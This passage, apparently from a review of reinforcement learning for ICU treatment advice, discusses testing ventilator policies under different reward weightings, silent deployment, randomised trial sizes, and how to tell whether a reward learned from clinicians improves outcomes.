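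Roggeveen and colleagues scored each promising policy under several rewards. They trained 69,120 ventilator models, using six weightings of short-term lung function against final outcomes such as death, and derived two policies from each model. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well at first, but 44% of these scored poorly when the researchers changed the weighting.

A policy that does well under every weighting is a safer choice when nobody knows which weighting is right. However, all six rewards had the same components, so this test can't detect a missing component. The researchers also had only about 335 admissions for testing, so some policies may have done well by luck.

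### Silent deployment and trials

In a silent deployment, a program receives current patients' data and makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. This can reveal missing data, delays and dangerous recommendations before they affect anyone. Researchers could also ask doctors to explain their decisions when they make them, before they know the outcome. But silent deployment can't show whether the advice helps, because nobody follows it. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment also raises problems of consent, since the program may produce useful information that doctors don't receive.

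A randomised trial can measure the effect of the advice if its main outcome is something patients care about and not the learned reward. Detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 18% would usually take about 2,700 patients in each group.

Few trials of this kind exist. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials up to November 2025, five of AI and five of other decision support, with about 100,000 patients in total. In eight, the tool improved some part of the care process, such as protocol adherence, but only two trials reported lower mortality. One of those tested a sepsis prediction model and the other an early-warning system, which both identify patients at risk rather than choose a series of treatments.

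Reinforcement learning has reached large trials in lower-risk settings. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a program that encourages physical activity. For hospital treatment, OVISS and the diuretic study were both retrospective, and Tan and colleagues say their system still needs silent deployment and other prospective tests. As of December 2026, no trial or silent deployment of hospital treatment advice based on a reward learned from clinicians appears to have reported results.

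Even a successful trial would only test the system as a whole, including how doctors responded to the advice. To find out whether the learned reward was responsible, researchers would need to compare it with a hand-written reward used with the same algorithm. If the two resulting policies agreed on 90% of decisions, most patients would receive similar treatment and the trial would have to be very large. A cheaper first step would be to collect the decisions on which the policies disagree and ask clinicians which recommendation they prefer, without telling them which reward produced it.
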